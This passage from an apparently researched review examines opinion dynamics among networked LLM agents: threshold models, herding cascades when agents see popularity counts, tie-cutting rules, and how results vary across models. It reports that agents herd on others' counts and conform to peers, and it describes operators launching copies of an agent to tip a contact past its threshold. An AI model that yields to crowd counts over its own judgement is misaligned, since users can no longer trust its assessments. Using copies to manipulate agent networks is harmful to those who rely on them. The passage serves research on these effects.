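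The choice of topics also matters. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), agents moved towards the scientific consensus even when all of them began with false beliefs. One of the conservative positions in Coppolillo and colleagues' study denied that humans are the main cause of global warming. An agent that abandons that position may be moving towards the evidence, which in this case supports the liberal side.

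### Arguments, compromises and many issues

In threshold models, agents see only which of two positions each contact holds, so influence depends on how many contacts hold each position. Fadel and colleagues' agents read only two or three sentences of reasoning from each neighbour and had to work out from the text who disagreed with them.

Counts still strongly affect agents that can also read the content. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the music-download experiment for AI agents. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs it also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. With all 13 models, showing these counts shifted recommendations away from those of agents that judged alone, and parallel populations ended up with different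 favourites. When Flint and colleagues let agents in the naming game add a short justification to each choice, larger groups still became more predictable.

Who expresses a view can influence an agent, as well as how many do. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, found that agents conform more to others with the same persona. A threshold model can account for this by weighting types of contact differently, as El and colleagues did for friendly and unfriendly contacts. New arguments are harder to account for, because nobody can measure in advance how agents will respond to every possible text.

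Agents that write in sentences can also qualify a position or propose something in between. Fadel and colleagues cite a study in which agents allocating funds kept more diversity when they formed opinions freely than when they chose from a list. Experiments that make agents choose between two letters may therefore overstate how readily they agree.

If agents hold positions on several issues, someone also has to decide which differences make two agents incompatible. Suppose a random network has six ties per agent, and each agent tosses a coin for its position on each of three issues. The same opinions then lead to very different networks:

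| Rule for cutting ties | Ties left per agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement | 0.75 | Small fragments |
| Disagreement on at least two issues | 3 | One connected group with 94% of agents |
| Disagreement on all three | 5.25 | One connected group with over 99% of agents |

With a single issue, these agents would split into two large camps. Under the second rule they don't, because agents with intermediate views link those that disagree about everything. For example, an agent holding AAA keeps its tie to one holding AAB, which keeps its tie to one holding ABB, which keeps its tie to one holding BBB.

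The software largely determines what counts as incompatible for the purchasing assistants, and a model with two positions describes them fairly well unless somebody writes a converter between the formats. A model of agents that argue about policy needs a separate rule for when an agent judges positions incompatible, and researchers would have to measure that judgement in the same way as the response to peers.

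### Agents and ties that do not last

In the models, an agent keeps its identity and contacts when it changes its mind. But an operator can copy an AI agent, wipe its memory or give it new instructions.

Copying an AI agent can push one of its contacts past a threshold without persuading any other agent first. Suppose an agent switches to position B when half of its contacts hold it, and three of its ten contacts do. If the operator of one of those three launches four copies that also connect to the agent, seven of its 14 contacts hold B and it switches. It is unclear whether an AI agent would treat the original and its four copies as one source or five. In Bandaru and colleagues' debates, neutral agents did not side more with a debater that ran on their own model, which suggests that agents don't notice when they share a model.

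An operator can also rewrite the instructions of all its agents overnight. In a threshold model, this is an outside shock rather than a cascade. When one company runs hundreds of assistants, it may be better to model the company as a single agent with its own threshold and all its assistants' ties.

Whether a tie stays cut after an agent loses its memory depends on where the cut is recorded. A platform's block list keeps the tie cut even if the agent has forgotten the dispute, but if the record is only in the agent's memory, a reset restores the tie. Suppose that in each round, an open tie between two opponents has a 30% chance of breaking, and a broken one has a 10% chance of being restored by a reset. In the long run, $0.1/(0.1+0.3)$, or 25%, of such ties are open. As in Henry and colleagues' model, the two groups therefore never separate completely.

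A block list can also outlast the disagreement that caused it. If new instructions move an agent from B to A, its old blocks still separate it from other agents that hold A, and it may be unable to find out why they don't answer. In the coevolving voter models, by contrast, an agent that changes sides can soon find partners on its new side.

These are faults in the rule for ties, so a better response function won't fix them. A model of AI agents also needs rules for which agents remember a cut tie and what happens to it when an agent is replaced. It may also need to let influential agents lose their influence over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, interacted heavily but hardly adapted to one another, and that none stayed influential for long. Passaro and colleagues' result that a few committed agents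 at the hubs can overturn a convention would tell us little about a network where the hubs keep changing. But agents on Chirper.ai did grow more similar to those they followed, so Moltbook may not be typical.

### Do the findings hold for stronger models?

Susceptibility to the crowd has been tested most widely, and it mostly falls as models improve. Among Hashemi and colleagues' 13 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index strayed less from their independent judgement when they saw songs ranked by popularity (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 came close to the human result from the original experiment, while the small Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. Song et al. (2026) also found in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* that larger models resist social influence better.

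Greater resistance did not make populations correct their early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had, but the AI populations showed no such consistent trend. The comparison is rough because the people listened to the songs and downloaded them.

Arguments may work differently from counts. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave five agents strong views for car subsidies and five strong views against, and let all ten read one another's statements for 20 rounds. With nobody to talk to, every agent stayed on its assigned side. Discussion changed that for some models:

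| Model | Spread of opinions, no discussion | Spread after discussion | Agents still on their side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

The opposing camps stayed apart with GPT-4.1, the oldest of the five models, but largely dissolved with two much stronger models. A capable model may discount a bare number but accept a good argument. It may also defend its own judgement of a song more firmly than a view assigned by a prompt. Age alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini 3.7 Flash did not converge and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 converged the most in a test with milder views. Each result is based on three to five runs.

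If agents can cut ties, when they do so matters most for models that yield to other agents. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 would probably move much closer together if their ties lasted, but stay on their sides if the ties broke early. GPT-4.1 agents would stay divided whether or not they kept talking.

The models also differ in how much they prefer to hear from agents with similar views. In another version, agents read everyone's statements and then chose whose to hear. GPT-4.1 agents clearly preferred those with similar views, and their opinions stayed further apart than when everyone heard everyone, with a final spread of 0.44 instead of 0.34. Claude Sonnet 5 agents had a weaker preference, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents had almost none. When GPT-4.1 agents started out neutral, neither discussion nor choosing whom to hear divided them.

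Other findings have had no such test. The degree-dependent thresholds come from Mistral 7B, the shifts with plausibility and persona come from models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the clearest case of agents splitting into camps comes from GPT-3.5. The result on camps is the least safe to generalise, because models differ in whether they favour like-minded contacts.

### How far a better response function can go

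Threshold models today don't have to use strict thresholds. A soft response function that depends on degree allows for chance, a lean towards one position and the different behaviour of well-connected agents, and negative weights allow for contacts that push an agent away from their own position. Simple models also predict more than one might expect. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues took a standard model, in which agents average what they hear but stay partly attached to their starting opinion, and fitted it to Claude Opus 5. Given only the starting opinions, it predicted the 20 rounds of discussion with a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for assuming that nobody changes. For GPT-4.1 the improvement was smaller, from 0.26 to 0.20.

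Researchers can also measure richer response functions with a feasible number of queries, as long as the inputs are counts. An agent with ten contacts that each hold A or B can face 11 different situations. If contacts can also be undecided, there are 66, and if they hold A or B and run on either of two models, there are 286. At 200 queries per situation, measuring all 286 takes 57,200 queries, a small fraction of what Baumann and Starnini used for a single post.

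Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, call for new theory instead. They argue that these agents bring knowledge and social habits from training and keep learning from what they read. Researchers can account for what agents bring from training by measuring the response function for each model. Continued learning is harder to accommodate, because an agent that has read 50 rounds of argument may no longer respond as it did when it was measured, and a table of counts doesn't include the arguments that changed it.
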